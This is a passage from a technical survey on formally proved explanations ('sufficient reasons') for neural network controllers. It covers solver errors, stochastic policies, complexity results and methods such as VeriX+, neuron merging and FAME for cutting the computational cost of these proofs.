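They can also loosen the rules, for example by allowing each lidar reading to differ by a few percent from the expected value. The resulting reasons are safer but may be longer. If the allowed difference is large enough, an early lidar reading no longer determines the later ones, and the advantage of explaining the steps together starts to disappear.

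### Numerical errors and random choices

Most solvers calculate with rounded numbers and accept small violations of their constraints. Selvey and colleagues set Gurobi's tolerance for whole-number variables to one billionth, yet some queries still produced large errors. They excluded ten planning problems because at least one query in each violated a constraint by more than 0.5. That threshold is high when many of the variables are either 0 or 1, so smaller errors may remain in the results they kept. The GridWorld proofs could also be affected, because Bassan and colleagues had the Marabou solver use Gurobi for part of its work.

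A false SAT makes deletion keep a feature it could have dropped, so the reason is too long. A false UNSAT makes deletion drop a necessary feature, so the reason is false. An engineer can expose a false SAT by running the network on the counterexample, but can only search for a false UNSAT by trying many random values for the free features.

All the definitions so far assume that the same state always leads to the same action, but many trained policies output probabilities and draw an action from them. If the vehicle brakes with probability 0.99 in (1,1,1), even fixing all three inputs does not guarantee that it brakes, so no sufficient reason exists.

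Selvey and colleagues suggest asking whether the free features could change the distribution over actions. This is a strict test, since even a change from 0.99 to 0.98 would count. It might be more practical to require that the probability of the recorded action stay at or above some limit, such as 0.95. The guarantee then weakens with every step. Over eight steps, the probability of the whole recorded sequence is guaranteed to be at least 0.95^8, or about 0.66.

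### Explaining a simpler policy instead

Some researchers avoid these difficulties by explaining a policy that people can read, such as a decision tree or a list of rules. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn logical rules from examples of an agent's behaviour, using terms that users define beforehand. They measure how well the rules match the agent by calculating an "activation rate" for each action. They also compare rules from different stages of training, which can reveal that a policy has changed even though its total reward has not.

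But a good match on recorded behaviour doesn't make the rules equivalent to the network. Suppose we summarise the original braking controller as "brake exactly when the lidar detects an obstacle". This rule is right in six of the eight possible states, including both states of the recorded execution. A solver would confirm that, under the rule, a lidar reading of 0 forces the vehicle to go. That is false of the network, which brakes in (0,1,1) because the camera detects the obstacle.

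A solver could search for an input on which the decision tree and the network choose different actions. If it proves that no such input exists (UNSAT), every reason that holds for the tree also holds for the network. However, this query contains the whole network, so it may be as hard as explaining the network directly. Engineers could also let the tree control the vehicle, so that its explanations describe the actual controller, but it might drive worse.

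*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses trees for the narrower purpose of explaining a shield, which blocks actions that carry too high a risk and leaves the network to choose among the rest. In the paper's example, a vehicle is 4 metres behind an object, and an operator asks why the shield won't let it keep its speed. One tree classifies the situation as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. A second shows that only braking is safe below 5 metres. A third shows that at constant speed the gap would shrink to 2 metres, after which even braking couldn't prevent a collision.

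When braking is the only action the shield permits, that fully explains why the vehicle braked, whatever the network computed. When every action is safe, the shield permits all of them, and the trees don't show why the network selected one. The shield also depends on an abstract model of the world, so it has the same weakness as a hand-written transition relation. The advantage of this approach is that Rieder and colleagues present the trees as an account of the shield, which does restrict what the vehicle can do, and never as an account of the network.

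### What a true reason leaves out

A sufficient reason describes which action the network chooses for its inputs, not how it computes that choice. Two networks that choose the same action in every state have the same reasons, even if their weights are completely different. The reason {x1} doesn't show that the braking controller's ReLU makes the second detection redundant, or that the battery indicator is connected to the score with a weight of 0.1. This connection is harmless while the indicator reads 0 or 1, but if a fault made it read 6, the score on an empty road would be 0.6 and the vehicle would brake unnecessarily. The gradient misses both sensors but does show this weight. Bassan and colleagues mention explanations in terms of hidden neurons as a possible extension of their work.

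Length also limits how useful these explanations are. The forward method's GridWorld reasons contain 18 input values on average, and people would probably learn little from such a list. Researchers in this area generally assume that shorter explanations are better without testing this on people. Selvey and colleagues measure what fraction of the input an explanation contains, and Yu and colleagues call their shorter reasons "presumably easier to interpret by humans". Neither paper includes a user study, nor does the one by Bassan and colleagues. By contrast, Veronese and colleagues complain that work on explaining reinforcement learning in general depends mostly on user studies, whose results are hard to compare.

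None of the studies of saliency maps and causal explanations described earlier included sufficient reasons, so they don't fill this gap. Researchers could compare scores and reasons directly by showing people one or the other and asking them to predict the controller's action in new states. The reason {x1} would let them predict the braking vehicle's action with certainty in four of its eight states, but wouldn't help with the other four. The complete reason, "x1 = 1 or x2 = 1", covers all six states in which the vehicle brakes.

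## What the proofs cost and how the cost is being reduced

The computation needed to find a sufficient reason depends on how many solver queries the search makes and how hard each one is. Researchers have tried to reduce both.

### Why one query can be hard

For any input, a ReLU is either on, when its sum is positive, or off, when its output is 0. Given the right on/off pattern for a SAT query, a computer could quickly find a suitable input, because the rest of the problem is linear. Verification is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly.

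Verification is also as hard as any problem in NP. This can be shown with 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some choice of 0s and 1s satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The braking controller already contains an "or", since 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) is 1 if either sensor reads 1 and 0 if neither does. A clause with three terms also needs only one ReLU, with 1 − c standing for "not c". A network that adds up m clauses outputs m exactly when all of them hold, so checking whether its output can reach m solves the 3-SAT problem.

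If the inputs are real numbers between 0 and 1, one more ReLU per input rules out fractions. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so subtracting it from the output for each input keeps the output below m when any input is fractional. A fast algorithm for every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP.

### Some explanations are harder than others

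*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) classifies several explanation tasks for models with 0/1 inputs. In the table, "polynomial" means a fast algorithm exists. A perceptron is a network with no hidden layer, so it only compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

| Task | Decision tree | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
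| Check whether a set is a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find a minimum reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a smallest contrastive set | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Count the inputs that lead to a given decision | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, are easy to check. A counterexample quickly shows that a set of features is not a reason, but there may be no short proof that it is one. Deletion finds a minimal reason with at most one such coNP check per feature.

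Finding a minimum reason is harder because it requires searching for a set of at most k features and checking that every input with the same values for those features leads to the same action. This puts the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that would be in NP if the computer could also call an NP solver in a single step. Most theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than NP. Finding a smallest contrastive set stays in NP because a single input that changes the action by altering at most k features is enough to confirm the answer.

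Restricting the free features to a small region doesn't lower the complexity class of finding a minimum reason. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete with or without a radius ε, for both discrete and continuous inputs.

Accepting a high probability instead of certainty makes the problem harder still. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies sets of features that determine a decision with probability at least δ. Deciding whether a set of at most k features does this is complete for NP^PP, a class of problems that combine searching with counting. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive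 number. Returning all d features is already within a factor of d, so a fast algorithm could guarantee little improvement on that.

Part of the difficulty is that monotonicity fails. Suppose the vehicle brakes in (0,1,1), and each free input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With nothing fixed, it brakes with probability 0.75. Fixing the lidar (x1) at 0 lowers this to 0.5, so for δ = 0.7 the empty set qualifies but {x1} does not. Deletion can therefore return the wrong answer. If it tests the camera (x2) first, it keeps the camera, because fixing only the other two features gives a probability of 0.5. It then frees those two and returns {x2}, although the empty set also qualifies.

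*Unifying Formal Explanations* shows that monotonicity holds if we average over many decisions instead of explaining one. With a fixed dataset, a fast algorithm can find a minimal set of features that determines the network's decisions with average probability δ. For single decisions, the paper rules out any bounded approximation of the smallest set. An averaged explanation could show an engineer which sensors the vehicle generally relies on, but not why it braked in a particular state. Its guarantee covers only the recorded data.

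### What extra steps add

Unrolling a network over k steps multiplies the number of inputs and ReLUs by k, but the query stays in the same complexity class if the transition rules are simple constraints. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe proved that even checking a reason becomes PSPACE-complete for infinite behaviour.

Marzari and colleagues explain that when a solver bounds the output instead of examining patterns, its safe estimate of the states a controller can reach becomes looser with every step, so it has to split the region more often.

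### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theorists long made a more precise assumption about how hard 3-SAT is, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn). In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this is false, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm takes time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), multiplied by a polynomial, and this exponent is below cn for every positive c once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis. Both algorithms can count the solutions too, and both results have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

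NP-completeness is unaffected because it depends on translations between problems, like the one from clauses to ReLUs above, and not on how long the problems take to solve. P versus NP was still open in early November, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), so the P ≠ NP assumption behind results such as the one by Wäldchen and colleagues had not been refuted.

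Exponential lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are no longer justified. The translation above uses one ReLU per clause and one per variable. Together with this translation and a standard result that limits the number of clauses, the hypothesis would have implied that verifying some ReLU networks takes time exponential in their number of ReLUs. That argument no longer works, so a subexponential algorithm may exist.

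The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't apply directly to neural networks. A program would first have to express a network's weighted sums as clauses, which takes extra variables for the arithmetic. A TurtleBot network has only 64 hidden neurons but about 1,400 weights, each several bits long, so the clauses would contain far more than 64 variables.

It will not speed up today's solvers either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers any input a computer could store. Practical SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which adds a new clause whenever the search reaches a dead end, and Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat it.

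### Fewer queries

Deleting one feature at a time takes 784 queries for a 28 × 28 image. VeriX and its successor VeriX+, two programs that find minimal reasons for neural networks' decisions, try to delete features in a good order. According to Boumazouza and colleagues, the order strongly affects both the size of the reason and the time needed to find it, but Selvey and colleagues found only a moderate effect in most of their planning problems.

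VeriX+ also uses a binary search:

1. Split the features into two halves and ask, in one query, whether freeing the whole first half can change the decision.
2. If the answer is UNSAT, free that half at once.
3. If it is SAT, split the half again and repeat. A single feature that fails stays fixed.
4. Treat the second half in the same way, leaving everything already freed free.

Binary search takes 20 queries instead of 1,024 if just one of 1,024 features has to stay, but it can take almost twice as many queries as testing them one at a time if nearly all have to stay. It saves queries when the reason is small compared with the input. It would save little on one TurtleBot decision, which has nine inputs, but could save more on an eight-step run with 72 inputs and a reason containing about six of them.

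Binary search keeps the explanation exact and minimal because it frees each batch only after a proof about the whole batch, and the result is the same as deleting one at a time in that order. However, VeriX+ limits the region the proofs cover. In Boumazouza and colleagues' tests, each free pixel could change by at most 0.05 on images of handwritten digits and 0.01 on traffic signs.

ViTaX, Wang and colleagues' method that considers one dangerous alternative, needs only about ten queries for 1,024 features, but it also gives up minimality.

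### Explaining a smaller network first

Making the network smaller reduces the cost of each query. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* does this by merging neurons that behave alike, such as several that all output values close to 1 in the region being checked. To test whether a feature can be freed, the program works as follows:

1. Build a small network and compute its output range for each class with the feature free.
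2. If the chosen class's lowest value is at least as high as every other class's highest value, free the feature.
3. Otherwise, take a counterexample from the small network and run the original network on it. If the original's decision changes too, the feature has to stay.
4. If the original's decision doesn't change, the counterexample came from the merging. Split some of the merged neurons and try again.

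The paper illustrates this with a toy network that has three inputs and two classes. With only the third input fixed, the smaller network with merged neurons gives ranges of 17 to 59 for the chosen class and 4 to 28 for the other. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that fixing the third input guarantees the chosen class. After the program splits one neuron from the merged group, the ranges are 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which no longer overlap and so prove that it does.

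Bassan, Elboher and colleagues tested the method on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table compares the method with deletion on the original network. The last two columns show the average number of features left in the reason when the program had to stop after 100, 1,000 or 10,000 seconds.

| Dataset | Original network: time (s) | With merging: time (s) | Original: features at time limit | With merging: features at time limit |
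|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 | 122 | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 | 10,235 | 502 | 231 |

Merging saved 36% to 56% of the time, but explaining a traffic sign still took nearly three hours. If the program runs to the end and the solver answers every query, it finds the same minimal reason as ordinary deletion. Stopping early still gives a valid reason, but it may not be minimal.

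Most of the work can be done on small networks, but refining the network as needed leaves fewer features in the reason than reducing it by a fixed amount. On the digits, 204 features remained at the time limit with refinement, compared with 286 when the network was reduced to 50% of its neurons and 507 when it was reduced to 10%.

### Freeing many features at once

FAME, Boumazouza and colleagues' method, tries to free large batches of features together and doesn't need an order of deletion. Proving separately that each feature can be freed would not justify freeing them all at once, because each proof assumes that the other features stay fixed, as in the example of the vehicle's two redundant sensors.

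FAME instead calculates how much the whole batch could do in the worst case. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it over the relevant range. This gives a linear upper limit on how far the output for each alternative decision i can exceed the output for the chosen decision c. For a batch A, the certificate is

Φ(A) = max over i ≠ c of [ bi + Σ cij ], summed over every feature j in A.

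Here bi is the limit at the original input, and cij is the most that freeing feature j can add to it. If Φ(A) is negative, no combination of changes to the batch can make an alternative win. Because the certificate adds up the contributions, it accounts for features that are harmless individually but not together.

We can calculate it for the braking controller, with inputs anywhere between 0 and 1. The vehicle goes if 0.5 − f is at least 0. The sum inside the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, and the straight line above the ReLU on that range gives

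0.5 − f ≤ 0.5 − 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 0.1·x3.

At (1,1,1) the right-hand side is −0.6. Freeing either sensor can add 0.5 and freeing the battery input can add 0.1.

| Inputs freed together | Φ | Does it prove braking? |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1 | Yes |
| Camera | −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1 | Yes |
| Lidar and camera | −0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.4 | No |
| Lidar and battery | −0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0 | No |

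The third answer is right, since the vehicle goes when both sensors read 0. The fourth is too cautious, because the camera alone forces braking, but the straight line is too far above the ReLU to prove it. If we recompute the limit with the camera fixed at 1, the sum inside the ReLU can't exceed 0, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the limit falls to −0.5. The lidar and the battery can then both be free.

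FAME uses the same idea on a larger scale. It first assumes that at most m features change at once, which keeps the lines close to the ReLUs. Under that assumption, it frees the largest batch of features it can. It then recomputes the limits with those features free and looks for another batch. When no more batches pass, it tests the remaining features one at a time.

Choosing the largest batch is a knapsack problem because every feature uses up some of the margin over each alternative, and no margin may run out. This problem is NP-hard with more than two classes, so FAME repeatedly picks the feature that uses the smallest share of any margin. In a single round, this shortcut was 9 to 12 times faster than an exact solver on most of the networks and freed nearly as many features.

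The resulting reason is always sufficient within the region, but it may contain features that an exact solver could free. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore tested FAME both alone and followed by VeriX+, which removes those features. The table gives average reason sizes and times.

| Network | VeriX+: features | Time (s) | FAME alone: features | Time (s) | FAME, then VeriX+: features | Time (s) |
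|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 | 224 | 13.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 | 114 | 33.8 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 | 333 | 9.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 | 322 | 138.1 |

FAME alone was 25 times faster than VeriX+ on the last network. Most of that speedup is lost if the user also wants a proof of minimality, because the final VeriX+ stage took about 131 seconds. That stage left the average explanation size unchanged. FAME's explanations were larger than those of VeriX+ on the fully connected traffic-sign network, although Boumazouza and colleagues say that FAME consistently gives smaller ones.

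VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional layers that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. FAME finished on every image it processed, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 2/255. A single round freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, because the limits become loose in a deep network. Repeated rounds freed 476 pixels and took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU.

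That leaves about 548 pixels in the reason, more than half the picture. The paper also gives an average of only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which adds a last round of individual tests. These tests can't reduce the number of freed pixels, so the two averages probably cover different sets of images. If 241 pixels are freed, the reason contains about three quarters of the picture.

### Networks that supply their own reasons

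Another approach, used in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, is to train a network to output a sufficient reason along with each decision. The explanation then takes little more computation than the decision itself. But training can only make the selected features likely to be sufficient, and they may be insufficient for a new input. The user therefore has no proof that the reason is sufficient and no guarantee that it is minimal.

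A solver can restore part of the guarantee with one query per decision, which takes much less computation than a full search by deletion. If the query returns UNSAT, the network's own explanation is a proved reason, though perhaps not a minimal one. If it returns SAT, the program can add features or restart the search from the full set. This approach works for an existing controller only if the engineer is willing to retrain it and accept that it may behave differently.

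### The price of a score

A gradient for a TurtleBot network takes a few thousand multiplications. Estimating Shapley values takes more. Suppose we score the recorded action as 1 and any other action as 0, and reveal the nine inputs in a random order, running the network once at the start and again after each input. A thousand random orders take 10,000 runs, or about 14 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. By a standard statistical bound, each estimated score is then within 0.1 of the exact value at least 98% of the time, if the unrevealed inputs are independent.

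Exact Shapley values can be harder to compute than a minimum reason. Suppose that each unknown input is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that we score BRAKE as 1 and GO as 0. In state (1,1,1), the exact values are 0.125 for each sensor and 0 for the battery. They add up to 0.25, which is 1 minus the share of all states in which the vehicle brakes, 0.75. A fast way to compute exact values would therefore also be a fast way to count the inputs that lead to braking. Barceló and colleagues' table lists this counting task as #P-complete even for a perceptron, for which a minimum reason is easy to find. Theorists generally believe that #P problems are harder than those in Σ₂ᵖ, so in the worst case exact Shapley values are at least as hard to compute as a minimum reason.

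Saliency scores take little compute in practice because an estimate is good enough. A Shapley value is an average, so a few rare inputs hardly affect it, whereas a single counterexample refutes the claim that a reason is sufficient. If counterexamples make up a millionth of the region, 10,000 random samples will miss them all 99% of the time.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* compares proved explanations with those from Anchors and SIS, two sampling methods that select features. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but the features it selected were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the photographs. SIS did no better and was sometimes slow. On the digits it averaged 323 seconds, longer than the 122 seconds for a proved minimal reason, and its selections were sufficient only 22% of the time.

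### From images to controllers

The experiments with VeriX+, merged networks and FAME explain single image classifications, not sequences of actions. The forward method for sequences should still be able to use binary search, merging and FAME, because each of its queries uses a single copy of the network. When TurtleBot turns on the spot, a program could fix any lidar reading determined by a fixed earlier reading and let the others vary within their ranges, which gives the kind of region that FAME's certificate requires.

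Unrolled queries look less promising for FAME because eight linked copies of a controller with two hidden layers behave like a network with 16 hidden layers, and FAME's first round achieved almost nothing on a much shallower ResNet. Ignoring the links between steps would keep the limits tighter and the proofs sound, but would lose the shorter reasons that those links make possible. Nearly all the formal methods in Marzari and colleagues' comparison of verification tools handle one step at a time.

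The networks in these experiments vary widely in size. The parameter counts below follow from the published layer sizes, except for the docking controller's, which Arora and colleagues report.

| Network | Parameters | What researchers have explained |
|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot controller | about 1,500 | Runs of up to 8 steps, mostly with minimal reasons |
| MNIST, fully connected | about 8,000 | Single images, with minimal reasons |
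| ResNet-2B | more than 100,000 | Single images, without proof of minimality |
| Spacecraft docking controller | 75,273 | No formal explanation reported |

The docking controller has about 50 times as many parameters as a TurtleBot network but fewer than ResNet-2B, so FAME might be able to explain one of its actions. But parameter counts are only a rough guide to difficulty. The fully connected MNIST network has more parameters than a TurtleBot network because it takes 784 pixels as input, yet it has only 20 ReLUs, compared with 64 in the TurtleBot network, so each of its queries may well be easier.

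Controllers that read a few sensors are therefore better suited to these proofs than controllers that read camera images. If explaining each image took as long for a camera-based controller as it does for ResNet-2B, explaining eight steps separately would take more than four hours, and each explanation could still contain over half the pixels.
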